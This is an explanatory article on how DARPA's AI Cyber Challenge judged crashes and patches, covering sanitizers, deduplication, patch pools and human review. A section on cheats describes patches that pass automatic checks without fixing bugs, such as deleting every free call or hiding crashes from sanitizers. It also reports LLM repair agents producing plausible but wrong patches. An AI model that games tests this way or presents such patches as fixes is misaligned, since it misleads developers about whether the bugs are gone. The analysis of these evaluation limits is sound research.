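# Oracle design in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and what its results test

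## What was the AI Cyber Challenge, and what is an oracle?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition to build programs that find and fix security flaws in real open-source software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran it from August 2023 to August 2025 with ARPA-H, a sister agency for health research. Each team's program was called a cyber reasoning system (CRS). The organisers gave every CRS copies of widely used programs, after planting flaws in most of them, and left most of the judging to software. That software relied on oracles, which are procedures that decide whether an answer is correct. The simplest oracle in the competition checked whether a program crashed.

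### From announcement to final

DARPA had run one similar contest before, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016. According to Team Atlanta, which later won AIxCC, its programs worked on an artificial platform with only seven system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to read a file). AIxCC instead used software in daily use and gave competitors access to large language models (LLMs).

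DARPA announced the new contest on 9 August 2023. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) provide for $29.5 million in prizes: up to $7 million for small businesses at the start, $14 million for the semifinal and $8.5 million for the final. The semifinal was held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 42 entrants in *SoK*, the main published analysis of the competition, while DARPA (2024) reported receiving "nearly 40" systems; some teams may have registered without submitting one. Every system faced the same five projects, in which the organisers had planted flaws: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, the automation server Jenkins, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents.

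Seven teams advanced to the final, each with $2 million and a year to improve its system. In order of final placing, they were Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse. To receive the money and a place in the final, teams had to agree to publish their CRS as open-source software.

According to DARPA (2025), Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided credits to the semifinal teams. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in LLM credits, or $50,000 per finalist, and Microsoft contributed expert advice.

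The seven finalists had three unscored exhibition rounds between April and June 2025, and the scored round opened on 26 June. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced the results on 8 August. Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, won $3 million, and Theori, a group of AI researchers and security professionals in the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that integrate their systems into software that critical infrastructure depends on.

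### What the systems faced

The scored round ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on Microsoft Azure and $50,000 on LLM calls. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), submissions made after a system exceeded either budget did not count. Teams could use their own models if the organisers approved them beforehand and could reproduce them. Systems could use the internet only to reach the competition's servers, the approved LLM services and whatever they needed to build the software under test.

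The organisers sent out 53 challenges and scored 48 of them. The scored challenges came from 24 real projects, fourteen in C and ten in Java, ranging from libexif, an image-metadata library of 16,000 lines, to the network analyser Wireshark, at 4.9 million lines. Sixteen were full-scan challenges, in which a flaw could be anywhere in the codebase and a system had twelve hours to find and fix what it could. The other 32 were delta-scan challenges, which covered only the effects of one code change and lasted six hours. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two types imitate a developer's workflow, with a full scan when a project tags a new release and a delta scan when someone merges new code. The organisers planted 63 synthetic vulnerabilities, most of them written by hand and modelled on old, published flaws, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data.

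A CRS could earn points in four ways. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) describes three: finding an input that crashes the program, writing a patch that removes the cause without breaking the program's tests, and judging whether a static-analysis warning is true or false. Static analysis means examining code without running it, and the warnings came in a standard format called SARIF. The fourth was submitting a bundle, which stated that a particular crash, patch and warning all concerned the same vulnerability.

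DARPA revoked the teams' access to their own systems when the round opened. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching agents, treats this as a demand for operational robustness. Team Atlanta's system had a rule to leave alone any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the deadline, the team discovered that the organisers had put the prefix "ossfuzz" on the project names in its last integration test, so the rule could have disabled all patching. The machine that coordinated Lacrosse's system ran out of memory early in the round, and nobody could log in to restart it. Scores from the final therefore reflect both skill at finding and fixing bugs and skill at keeping a large distributed system running for six days.

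### A sixteen-byte example

A few lines of C show how a crash can serve as an oracle. The function `store_name` below reserves 16 bytes of memory and copies its input into them without checking the input's length.

```c
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdlib.h>
#include <string.h>

char *store_name(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char *name = malloc(16);
    memcpy(name, data, size);   /* nothing checks that size <= 16 */
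    return name;
}

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    free(store_name(data, size));
    return 0;
}
```

The second function is a harness, a small program that feeds supplied bytes into one part of the software under test. It has the name that libFuzzer, a standard fuzzing tool, looks for, and AIxCC's harnesses follow the same style. If this harness receives 20 bytes, `store_name` writes all 20 into a 16-byte space.

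On an ordinary machine nothing visible may happen. The processor stops a program that touches memory outside the pages the operating system has granted it, and Team Atlanta calls this the first oracle in fuzzing, but four stray bytes rarely leave a page. The usual Linux memory allocator even rounds a request for 16 bytes up to 24. A sanitizer closes the gap. It is instrumentation that the compiler adds to a program, and it stops the program and reports when the program does something forbidden, such as reading or writing outside a buffer. AddressSanitizer, the best-known one for C, surrounds every block of memory with a forbidden zone and checks each access against it. With AddressSanitizer switched on, the 20-byte input produces a report that, shortened, looks like this:

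```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 20
    in store_name              example.c:7
    in LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput  example.c:12
0 bytes after 16-byte region
```

The report gives the kind of error, the line, and the size of the block that the program overran. Anyone with the harness, the sanitizer and those 20 bytes can reproduce the error, and people can agree that something went wrong without relying on an opinion about the code. AIxCC called an input that reproducibly crashes a harness a proof of vulnerability (PoV). DARPA's first sample problem was similar but larger, a single C function from the Linux kernel with a heap buffer overflow that had been disclosed in 2021. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) complained that it came with no harness and no tests, so competitors had no supplied way to check an answer.

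The usual way to find such an input is fuzzing, which means running the program on many generated inputs and checking whether any makes it fail. libFuzzer alters sample inputs at random and keeps each variant that reaches code no earlier one had reached. Any input longer than 16 bytes works here, so libFuzzer would find one almost at once. If `store_name` copied only if the input began with a particular four-byte code, a random guess would succeed about once in 4.3 billion tries. Fuzzers have techniques for getting past a simple comparison like that, but far fewer for a field that the program first decrypts or decompresses. An LLM can sometimes read the code and work out what input it needs. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven finalists ran fuzzers in parallel, and that six also had an LLM produce starting inputs, usually by writing a Python script that generates the bytes.

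The crash oracle tests whether an input breaks a rule the sanitizer enforces, which is narrower than testing whether the program is secure. It fires on the 20-byte input even where the allocator's rounding makes the overflow harmless, but it does not fire if `store_name` gives one user's name to another. The rules differ by language. *AIxCC recap* (lkmidas, 2025), a competitor's account, lists AddressSanitizer and two companions for C, and Jazzer for Java. Java checks array bounds itself, so Jazzer detects other unsafe behaviour, such as running a command supplied by an attacker. No sanitizer can detect a bug in code that the harness never reaches. Five of the 53 challenges had no harness, and the organisers left only those five unscored.

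### One crash against every input

One crashing input proves that `store_name` has a bug, but proving that it has no such bug requires showing that no possible input crashes it. There are too many inputs to try them all. Those of exactly 16 bytes alone number 256^16, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that ran a million of them every second would need about 10^25 years. If a fuzzer runs all day without finding a crash, it has shown only that the inputs it tried don't crash the program.

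People can settle claims about all inputs by reasoning about the code. If the code runs `if (size > 16) size = 16;` before the copy, a two-line argument proves that this overflow cannot happen, but no one has such an argument for all of Wireshark.

The difference matters most for repairs, because a patch should remove the bug for every input. Suppose a system patches `store_name` to return early when `size` equals 20. The original PoV no longer crashes the program, but an input of 19 or 21 bytes still overflows the buffer. Team Atlanta's agents tested patches by re-running the PoV, so the team called a passing patch only "likely correct". AIxCC supplemented the re-run with functional tests, which check that the program still works normally, and with human review after the round. Its oracle for showing that a bug exists was still stronger than its oracle for showing that a patch has removed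 it.

The verifiability thesis is the claim that AI masters tasks sooner the more easily and automatically their answers can be checked. Systems did well in the competition on a task built around automatic checks, which looks like evidence for the thesis. But the organisers scored only tasks for which they had a check, so it is unclear whether the results test the thesis or assume it.

### Who wrote the main analysis

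Most of what is public about the final beyond the scoreboard comes from a February 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who took part in the event they analyse. Many worked at Georgia Tech, the home of the winning Team Atlanta. Others are from Texas A&M University, whose team was all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, and the research company SIFT, whose team was Lacrosse. Six of the 21 authors work for Kudu Dynamics, the contractor that helped DARPA run the contest.

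That gave them access no outsider had: the full competition database, the code of all seven systems, and conversations with the organisers and every finalist team. At least two security experts independently reviewed each system's code, and the teams read the passages about them before submission. The authors also include findings that are unflattering to the winner and the organisers. They report that Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every challenge drawn from one Java library, and they argue that standard tools with reliable engineering could have finished in the top three.

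The authors did not re-run any finalist's system, and the fuzzing set-up and one of the two patching agents they used for comparison came from Team Atlanta's own work. Their explanations of why particular systems stalled rely on logs that teams uploaded selectively, and they present these explanations as likely hypotheses. Counts taken directly from the database are about as trustworthy as the scoring itself, and outsiders can check some of them because AIxCC's archive holds the finalists' systems and the scoring pipeline. Judgements about whether a patch was actually correct, or how hard a challenge was, come from people with a stake in the contest, and nobody independent has yet repeated the work. The authors have promised to release their data once a venue accepts the paper.

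## How did the competition check that a vulnerability had been found?

To claim a vulnerability in the final, a system sent the organisers an input. The organisers ran their own build of the program on that input to see whether the program crashed. The system did not have to explain the bug. DARPA defined a vulnerability for the round as "one which enables a harness-reachable crash", so passing the check was almost the same as finding a vulnerability.

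### From submission to verdict

A submission had six parts: the challenge, the harness, the sanitizer to build it with, the fuzzing engine, the processor architecture and the input bytes. The engine had to be libFuzzer and the architecture x86-64, the design used in most PCs and servers, so a crash that appeared only on other processors could not score. For `store_name`, the function with the 16-byte buffer, a system would have named the harness and AddressSanitizer and attached the 20-byte input.

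The competition server first checked that the message was complete and returned a tracking number. It then tried to reproduce the crash, and the competing system could request the status of this check. After the round, the organisers audited the results and could bring in human reviewers.

With each challenge, the organisers supplied standard tools for building and running the harnesses, so a system could make nearly the same check privately, as often as its budget allowed, before submitting anything. The build was the slow part. Zhang and colleagues measured 16 seconds for one version of the Mongoose web server and 492 seconds for one version of Wireshark, on a machine with 128 cores. Once the build exists, testing another input usually takes a fraction of a second. This is fast enough for a program to use the check to guide its search as well as to confirm the result.

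The crash had to recur reliably and come from a fault in the software under test, not in the harness. If the harness for `store_name` read the first byte of its input without checking that the input was non-empty, an empty input would make AddressSanitizer report an error before `store_name` ran. Such a PoV scored no points, but it did not count against the team's accuracy. An automated check cannot always determine whether a crash is the fault of the harness or the software under test. For example, if a harness calls a library's functions in an order that its documentation forbids, a developer may reasonably say that the library has no bug.

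In delta-scan challenges, the crash also had to depend on the code change, though the flaw itself could be older. For example, a flaw in an old function counted if the change switched on a setting that made the function reachable, because no input could have triggered the crash through the harness before.

### From naming the bug to crashing the program

DARPA initially proposed a more demanding check. Its draft rules, *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (December 2023), required a "proof of understanding" with every PoV. This file named the harness, the sanitizer that should catch the bug, and the lines of code responsible. The organisers would run the input under a private set of sanitizers, and the PoV would score only if the sanitizer that fired was the one the system had named. The lines of code would not affect the score. The flaw also had to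 belong to a class announced in advance and drawn from a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses kept by the US non-profit MITRE.

DARPA's worked example was a Linux kernel overflow from 2021. The faulty code, which receives encryption keys from other machines in a cluster, reserved memory using one length in the incoming packet but copied data using another. An attacker could therefore cause an overflow by declaring a small key and sending a large one. A fairly simple query in CodeQL, a static-analysis tool, had flagged this bug as one of 60 possible vulnerabilities in Linux, but someone would have to read all 60 warnings to learn which were real. Under the draft rules, a system would have had to find the overflow, identify the sanitizer for that class of bug, and produce an input that triggered it.

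Trail of Bits objected to the requirement to name the sanitizer. MITRE's list has separate entries for writing outside a buffer, reading outside a buffer, and operating outside a buffer's bounds in general, and a single bug can fit more than one of them. The 20-byte input to `store_name` causes an out-of-bounds write, which is also an operation outside the buffer's bounds. If the organisers had a sanitizer for each entry, a system that found a valid crash could lose its points by naming the wrong one. The company asked for sanitizers broad enough to avoid this.

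For the semifinal, the organisers kept the rule that the named sanitizer had to match the one triggered. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) lists six existing tools on which their sanitizers were based: KASAN and KFENCE, which check memory use in the Linux kernel; AddressSanitizer, MemorySanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer for other C code; and Jazzer for Java. AddressSanitizer catches both invalid reads and invalid writes, so choosing the right tool was easier than choosing the right MITRE entry.

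A semifinal system had to name the commit (a recorded code change) that had introduced the bug, rather than the lines of code. The organisers delivered each project as one large initial commit followed by a series of smaller ones that they had prepared, and introduced at most one vulnerability per commit. A correct commit identifier therefore identified the flaw, and the organisers could tell two planted flaws apart without analysing the crashes.

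For the final, DARPA dropped the proof of understanding and tested understanding in the separate SARIF and bundle tasks instead. Systems still named a sanitizer, but only to configure the build, and the crash no longer had to come from a sanitizer.

Under the new rule, failures that have little to do with memory errors also counted. libFuzzer reports a failure when a single input exceeds its time or memory limit. About half of the 23 Java flaws in Zhang and colleagues' published list of planted flaws exhaust time or memory. Another, in Apache POI, a library that reads Microsoft Office files, shuts down the whole Java program.

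Timeouts make the crash oracle less clear-cut. Whether an input overruns the 16 bytes in `store_name` doesn't depend on a chosen time limit, but whether a slow parser has failed does. A parser that needs 30 seconds for a small document might pass on a faster machine or under a longer limit. An infinite loop exceeds any limit.

### How the organisers counted vulnerabilities

The organisers knew which 63 flaws they had planted, but they did not fix the list of vulnerabilities before the round. DARPA calls the procedure "inductive". After the round the organisers pooled every valid PoV from every team with their own and sorted them into groups, each of which counted as one vulnerability. All the inputs in a group are variant PoVs of that vulnerability, and the organisers later used them to test patches. The scoring guide illustrates this with ten inputs, seven from four teams and three from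 the organisers:

| Vulnerability | Inputs from teams | Inputs from the organisers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four (one from team A, two from B, one from D) | One |
| 2 | One (A) | One |
| 3 | One (D) | One |
| 4 | One (C) | None |

Vulnerability 4 is on the list only because team C made the program crash, and a zero-day could be counted in the same way. A flaw that nobody planted or triggered was never counted. The results therefore show what share of the 63 planted flaws the systems found, but nobody can calculate what share of all the flaws in the software they found.

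The organisers had to sort PoVs carefully because one flaw can produce many crashing inputs. Lacrosse's system generated more than 1,200 PoVs for a single planted flaw. The semifinal rules counted a second PoV for the same flaw as an inaccurate submission. In the final, duplicates didn't lower a team's accuracy but earned nothing extra, so the organisers still had to recognise them. DARPA's guide lists two main methods for doing this, one based on the crash and the other on the organisers' patches.

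The crash-based method compares signatures taken from crash reports. A signature might consist of the type of error and the functions, or the exact lines, that the program was executing when it stopped. Inputs of 20 and 30 bytes both overflow `store_name` at the same line, so their signatures match and they count as one vulnerability. Two separate bugs in one long function look identical if the signatures include only function names. Too much detail can make one bug look like several, because a single unchecked length may cause crashes in different places depending on what the program does next.

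Patch-based deduplication groups PoVs by the patch that stops them causing a crash. If the organisers have a patch that fixes one planted flaw and nothing else, they can apply it and re-run all the PoVs. Those that no longer cause a crash belong to that flaw, wherever in the code the crashes occurred. This is closer to what a developer means by "the same bug", but it needs a patch for each flaw, and the organisers had none ready for flaws they did not know about.

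The organisers designed some challenges to make deduplication hard. In shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy written in C, they planted five heap buffer overflows in one long function that parses JSON, a common text format for data. The five crash reports differ only in the line number. According to Zhang and colleagues, systems that grouped crashes by function name, by general similarity or by a short token that libFuzzer prints could not tell the five apart. Such a system would keep the first overflow it found and discard any others as repeats.

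These could be counted as five vulnerabilities or one. Patching only the first line leaves the other four crashing, which supports counting five. But a programmer who noticed the pattern would probably fix all five in one edit, as some of the competing systems did. The organisers counted five because they had planted five, so the total depends partly on how finely they divided the code when they wrote the challenge.

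Timeouts are harder still to tell apart. Apache PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, had six planted flaws reachable through a single harness that extracts text. Four made the program run too long and two made it demand too much memory. The report of a buffer overflow identifies the instruction that caused it, but when a program exceeds a time limit, the fuzzer stops it at an arbitrary moment and the report shows where it was then. Two runs of the same endless loop can therefore give different reports, and two different loops can give similar ones if both spend most of their time in the same helper function.

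The PDFBox flaws also masked one another. Once a fuzzer had found an easy timeout, it kept triggering the same one and could not reach the two memory flaws. A human tester would fix the first bug and carry on. None of the seven systems tried to patch the program while testing or to distinguish finely between timeouts, and they found very little through this harness.

All the finalists removed duplicates before submitting, mostly by comparing stack traces, sanitizer reports or the inputs themselves. Theori and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain also used an LLM to group PoVs that seemed to share a cause, so their submissions depended partly on a model's judgement before reaching a check that otherwise didn't involve one.

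### How a Java flaw becomes a crash

Many serious flaws in Java programs do not corrupt memory or stop the program. The method below saves a file from an archive into a folder.

```java
void unpack(Path folder, String name, byte[] contents) throws IOException {
    Files.write(folder.resolve(name), contents);
}
```

The archive supplies `name`. If the archive contains an entry named `../notes.txt`, the two dots mean "one folder up", and Java writes the file outside the folder the user chose. This is a path traversal, which an attacker can use to overwrite files the archive should not be able to change. Java raises no error because this is an ordinary file write.

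Jazzer, the Java fuzzing tool, solves this with decoys. It inserts code that inspects the arguments to Java library methods that open files, start other programs or connect to the network, before those methods run. For path traversal, Jazzer picks a decoy file in a location the program has no reason to access. If the program is about to open that file, the input must have caused it to, so Jazzer stops the run and reports a finding. The organisers planted four path traversals, three of them in Commons Compress, a library for archives like the one in the example.

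Jazzer detects command injection, in which an attacker's text ends up in a command that the program passes to the operating system, in much the same way. It checks for attempts to start a program with the meaningless name `jazze`. No real software would do that by accident, so an input that causes it shows that an attacker can choose which program runs. Jazzer also reports to the fuzzer how close each attempted name came to `jazze`, which lets the fuzzer approach it a few letters at a time.

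In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. Two of the flaws planted in PDFBox allowed this. An XML document can direct the program reading it to fetch a second document from elsewhere, and the planted code did so. By default, Jazzer reports any attempt to open a network connection during the test, unless the harness's author has allowed it, so it needs no decoy for this class of flaw.

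These rules can be too narrow or too broad. An archive entry that escapes its folder but lands on a file other than the decoy is just as dangerous, but Jazzer doesn't report it. The network rule is too broad, since it would flag a program meant to download things. Zhang and colleagues record that Team Atlanta patched the Java sanitizers in its own fuzzing and that Shellphish loosened them. Shellphish's version would presumably flag near misses, which other parts of the system could then turn into the exact hits that the organisers' check required.

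### Real bugs that failed the check

Systems sometimes threw away valid PoVs because their own copy of the check differed slightly from the organisers'. This happened with a planted bug in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux machines. The bug is a double free, in which the program releases the same block of memory twice, and the crash appears only the second time the program processes the input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, which would have triggered the crash, but systems that ran an input only once missed it and discarded the input.

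Detecting a planted bug in dav1d, a video decoder, depended on the choice of sanitizer. The program calculates a number too large for the type of variable that holds it, which is a signed integer overflow. On an ordinary processor the number typically wraps round to a negative value and the program continues. AddressSanitizer checks memory accesses, so it reports an error only if the wrong number later sends the program outside a buffer. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks the arithmetic and reports the overflow at once. The same input could therefore pass or fail depending on which sanitizer the competing system chose. Only Trail of Bits' system handled this flaw successfully.

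Zhang and colleagues classify both cases as engineering failures by the teams. That seems right, because the organisers' check would have accepted either input with the correct settings. The cases still show that a definition of "reproducible crash" must specify the number of runs, the sanitizer and the limits on time and memory.

In principle, the organisers' check could also reject real bugs. Some crashes depend on chance, such as which of two threads reaches shared data first. If each run has an independent 1 in 100 chance of crashing, at least one crash will occur in 100 runs about 63% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, this falls to less than 10%. An attacker who can send a million requests could still trigger such a bug, but if a system found it, its PoV would probably be rejected and its accuracy would fall. Systems therefore had good reason to ignore these bugs.

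### Crashes with little security value

The check did not test whether an attacker could gain anything from a crash. Four of the 40 planted C flaws are null-pointer dereferences, in which the program tries to use a memory address that it never set. Usually the only result is that the operating system stops the program. This matters for a server that thousands of people rely on, but much less for a desktop tool that a user can restart.

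Ten of the 25 zero-days were in C programs, and only two of those ten were buffer overflows of the `store_name` kind. Four were signed integer overflows like the one in dav1d, two were aborts, where a program deliberately stops itself (often because an internal check has failed), one was a memory leak, and one was an unspecified memory fault. Several of the Java zero-days were exhausted memory or runaway recursion. One was a missing class, which usually means a component is absent from the build.

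The type of crash is only weak evidence of whether a bug is a security vulnerability. An integer overflow can be harmless, or it can produce a wrong buffer size that lets an attacker take over the machine. A heap overflow may be in code that only reads a configuration file written by the machine's owner, who has no need to attack it. A harness feeds bytes straight into such a function, so the crash doesn't show who could supply those bytes in practice.

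DARPA could have required working exploits, as it did in its earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, where systems had to exploit their opponents but the programs were far simpler. Requiring an exploit for Wireshark or PDFBox would have made each success more meaningful but much rarer, and having experts rate every crash would have put human opinion back into the scoring. The looser standard is also defensible on its merits, because developers generally want to fix crashes whether or not anyone can exploit them. Still, AIxCC's vulnerability counts are counts of distinct crashes, and readers who take them for counts of security holes will overestimate what the systems found.

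### What the crash oracle could not see

A flaw that no harness reached was outside the competition, however serious it was. Under the semifinal rules, the harnesses determined which parts of the source code were relevant. In the final, 301 harnesses covered 24 projects. The network-traffic library nDPI had 55, while eight projects had one each, including HertzBeat, a monitoring system with about 78,000 lines of code. A single harness can reach a lot of code if it starts from the right place, so these counts are only a rough guide to coverage, but one harness is unlikely to exercise a whole application.

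The five challenges without harnesses used the FreeRTOS kernel, the lwIP network library, OpenSSL and two Java projects, jt808 and sms4j. Teams could write their own harnesses and submit what they found, but they got no extra budget or points for it. To score these findings, the organisers would have had to judge whether each new harness used the software fairly, and a crash does not show this. Zhang and colleagues list automatic harness writing among the things a future competition could test.

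Other flaws stay invisible even when a harness runs the faulty code, because nothing crashes. For example, a hospital records system might check whether a user has logged in but not whether the user is allowed to see a particular patient's file. Every request succeeds, so no sanitizer is triggered. MITRE's 2023 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, from which the draft rules took their classes, includes missing authorisation and improper authentication. The 63 flaws that the organisers planted for the final cover 34 of MITRE's weakness types, none of which concerns authentication or authorisation.

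The Java sanitizers show that this boundary can move, since path traversal did not crash anything either until someone invented the decoy file. The decoy worked because almost no program should let an attacker open a file outside the program's own folder. But the rules for who may read which patient's file differ between programs, and often nobody has written them down in a form that software could check. A tester could write such rules for one hospital system, but would have to start again for the next.

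## How did it check patches, and how often did wrong patches pass?

To check a patch, the organisers re-ran known crashing inputs on the patched program and ran its functional tests. A patch that passes every automatic check is called plausible, whether or not it is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave the competition's planted vulnerabilities to two simple repair agents and had people read the plausible patches. One agent produced no correct patch for 38% of the vulnerabilities it appeared to have fixed, and the other produced none for 46%.

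### Building and testing a patch

A patch submission had two parts: the challenge's identifier and a diff, a text file listing the source lines to remove and add. The system did not have to name the vulnerability or supply a crash. Under DARPA's scoring guide, the organisers applied the diff to a clean copy of the challenge, rebuilt the program and its harness, and ran every functional test they had. They tested each patch on its own, so changes that worked only together had to go into one diff. A patch could change only C code in a C challenge and only Java code in a Java challenge, and it could not fix the problem by altering the harness or the tests.

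The functional tests could include the project's own public tests and others that the organisers had written for the challenge. Systems did not always get a standard way to run them. A patch could therefore fail a hidden test even if it passed every test the system had. The system could find this out during the round by checking the submission's status on the competition server, and DARPA allowed it to revise the patch and resubmit. A patch that built but failed the functional tests did not count against the team's accuracy. The guide compares this to ordinary development, where a programmer proposes a change, the project's servers run the tests, and the programmer fixes whatever broke.

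The organisers ran the crash tests that decided the score only after the challenge's deadline. Before then, a system could re-run its own crashing inputs as often as it liked and use results from the hidden functional tests to improve a patch, but it got no feedback from the organisers' full set of hidden crash tests.

Checking a patch also takes much longer than checking an input, because every patch needs a new build and a new run of the tests. Team Atlanta reported that this took more than ten minutes for Nginx, so it limited the number of its patching agents. In the final, its system allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability, and building Wireshark took most of that time. Zhang and colleagues describe one Wireshark flaw that no finalist repaired, although a small agent from Team Atlanta's system could repair it in the laboratory.

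### Rivals' inputs as tests

To fix a vulnerability, a patch had to stop all of its variant PoVs, meaning every input from any team or from the organisers that triggered it. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, the paper on the fourth-placed system, state the requirement formally. For a patched program S′, it comes to this:

```
for every (h, san, I) in POVs:   not Trigger(h, san, I, S′)
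for every T in TestSuite:        Pass(T, S′)
```

Here `h` is a harness, `san` a sanitizer and `I` an input. The first line requires that no known input crashes the patched program, and the second that the program passes all its functional tests. The known inputs and the tests are both finite lists, so a wrong patch can satisfy both lines.

Vulnerability 1 in the scoring guide's example has five variants: A-1, B-1, B-2, D-1 and CA-1 (the last from the challenge's authors). If team A's patch stops A-1, B-1, D-1 and CA-1 but the program still crashes on B-2, the patch has not fixed the vulnerability, even though team A never saw B-2.

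The `store_name` function copies its input into 16 bytes without checking the length, and it illustrates which mistakes this method catches. Suppose the pool holds inputs of 17, 20, 24, 64 and 300 bytes, and one functional test stores the name "Ana" and reads it back.

| Change to `store_name` | 20-byte input alone | All five inputs | "Ana" test | Is the patch right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the copy if `size` equals 20 | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
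| Skip the copy if `size` is from 17 to 300 | Pass | Pass | Pass | No, 301 bytes still overflow |
| Never copy | Pass | Pass | Fail | No |
| Reserve `size` bytes instead of 16 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Probably |

The first patch fails against the pool, though it would have passed against a single PoV. The second is wrong but passes every check. The third fails the functional test. The fourth is correct unless another part of the program relies on names being 16 bytes long, which only someone who knows the program can determine.

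In the semifinal, a patch had to accompany a PoV that the same system had found, and the organisers scored it against that one input. Zhang and colleagues say the rule changed for the final partly because a system that wrote good patches but rarely found crashes had little chance to show it. In *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*, Trail of Bits expected the new rule to reward patches that removed the cause of a bug over patches that filtered out one input. Systems in the final could also earn credit for repairing bugs they had never triggered, as three did with some of the five overflows in shadowsocks-libev. According to Team Atlanta, Theori's system produced three correct patches without a PoV.

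The pool tested some patches less thoroughly than others. In the guide's example, the pool has only team C's input for vulnerability 4, so if team C patches it, the only crash test uses an input that team C already had, as in the semifinal. This would happen most often with flaws that only one team found, and with zero-days, because the organisers had no inputs for bugs they had not planted.

A large number of inputs does not guarantee variety either, since Lacrosse's 1,200 PoVs for one flaw might all have followed the same route through the code. The pool also depended on how the organisers sorted crashes by vulnerability. If they had assigned an input to the wrong vulnerability, they would have rejected a correct patch for failing to stop an unrelated crash.

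A deeper limitation is that the teams made all these inputs to crash the original program. Nobody studied a rival's patch to find a way around it, as an attacker would. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future competition could have systems attack each other's patches.

### Cheats that the tests would accept

Some patches stop every crash and pass the tests without fixing the bug, and DARPA banned these in writing. One ban covers what the guide calls "Superman defenses", which hide a problem by unrealistic means, such as fixing a double free by deleting every call to `free`. Without those calls, the program cannot release memory twice, but its memory use grows until the machine runs out. A functional test that lasts a few seconds may end before that happens.

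DARPA also banned patches that keep the sanitizer from detecting the bug. For example, a patch could run the dangerous code in a second process, so that the overflow would crash that process while the harness in the first finished normally. In Java, a patch could add a Security Manager, a built-in mechanism that blocks actions such as opening files. This could stop the program from opening Jazzer's decoy file without correcting the code that lets an attacker choose the file. Team Atlanta gives another example, a patch that wraps a Java program's entry point in code that catches every exception, so that errors no longer stop the program.

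A simple script could enforce some of the rules, such as the one against editing the tests. The ban on unrealistic fixes is harder to automate because it is partly a matter of degree. A good fix for a double free may well delete one of two calls to `free`. Deleting every call is clearly a cheat, but someone has to read the code to judge the cases in between.

DARPA therefore planned audits after the round, with "additional automated and human review", and could disqualify a team that broke the bans. The competitor lkmidas describes the organisers assessing patches by hand against all the teams' PoVs. The guide does not specify how many people would read a patch, what standard they would apply, or what would happen if they disagreed. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many patches the reviewers rejected. Some patches would have taken a long time to read, since DARPA reports that they ranged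 from a single line to a scoring patch of more than 300 lines.

An audit for cheating might miss honest mistakes. A patch that checks the wrong one of two length fields looks like a normal repair, unlike a patch that deletes every `free`, which looks suspicious at a glance.

### Reading the patches that passed

Finding out how often plausible patches are wrong requires reading them. Zhang and colleagues did this for patches from two agents, neither of which had competed on its own. They were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a component of Team Atlanta's system. MultiRetrieval is a basic loop that searches the code, writes a patch, tests it and tries again. Its prompts cover security, but it has no separate step for working out the cause of a bug. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025.

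The researchers gave Claude Code and MultiRetrieval a working PoV and the sanitizer's report for each of the 63 planted flaws, so neither agent had to find the flaws. Claude Code could write at most three patches per flaw in a run, while MultiRetrieval decided when to stop. Each agent ran three times on every flaw, and the researchers combined the results. They tested the patches automatically by building the program, re-running the PoV and running the functional tests. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that had passed.

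| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities | 63 | 63 |
| With a plausible patch | 53 | 57 |
| With a correct patch after review | 33 | 31 |
| With plausible patches but no correct one | 20 (37.7% of 53) | 26 (45.6% of 57) |

Claude Code appeared to repair 84% of the vulnerabilities and MultiRetrieval 90% when judged by the automatic checks alone. After review, these figures fell to 52% and 49%, putting MultiRetrieval slightly behind. The gap of two vulnerabilities is too small to rank the agents, but the reversal is a reason not to rank repair tools only by patches that pass automatic checks.

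The 20 and the 26 seem to count vulnerabilities, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as a share of generated patches. Subtracting them from 53 and 57 gives 33 and 31, the numbers of vulnerabilities with a correct patch. If they do count vulnerabilities, a vulnerability counts as repaired when any of three runs produced a correct patch. The figures then don't give the chance that a single plausible patch is wrong, which could be higher or lower.

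The laboratory check was probably weaker than the competition's. Zhang and colleagues mention reproducing the PoV but not re-running the inputs that all the teams had found. Some of the wrong patches might have failed on those inputs, so 38% and 46% may be too high for the final. Newer models might also do better. The figures could instead be too low if the reviewers missed errors, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers agreed.

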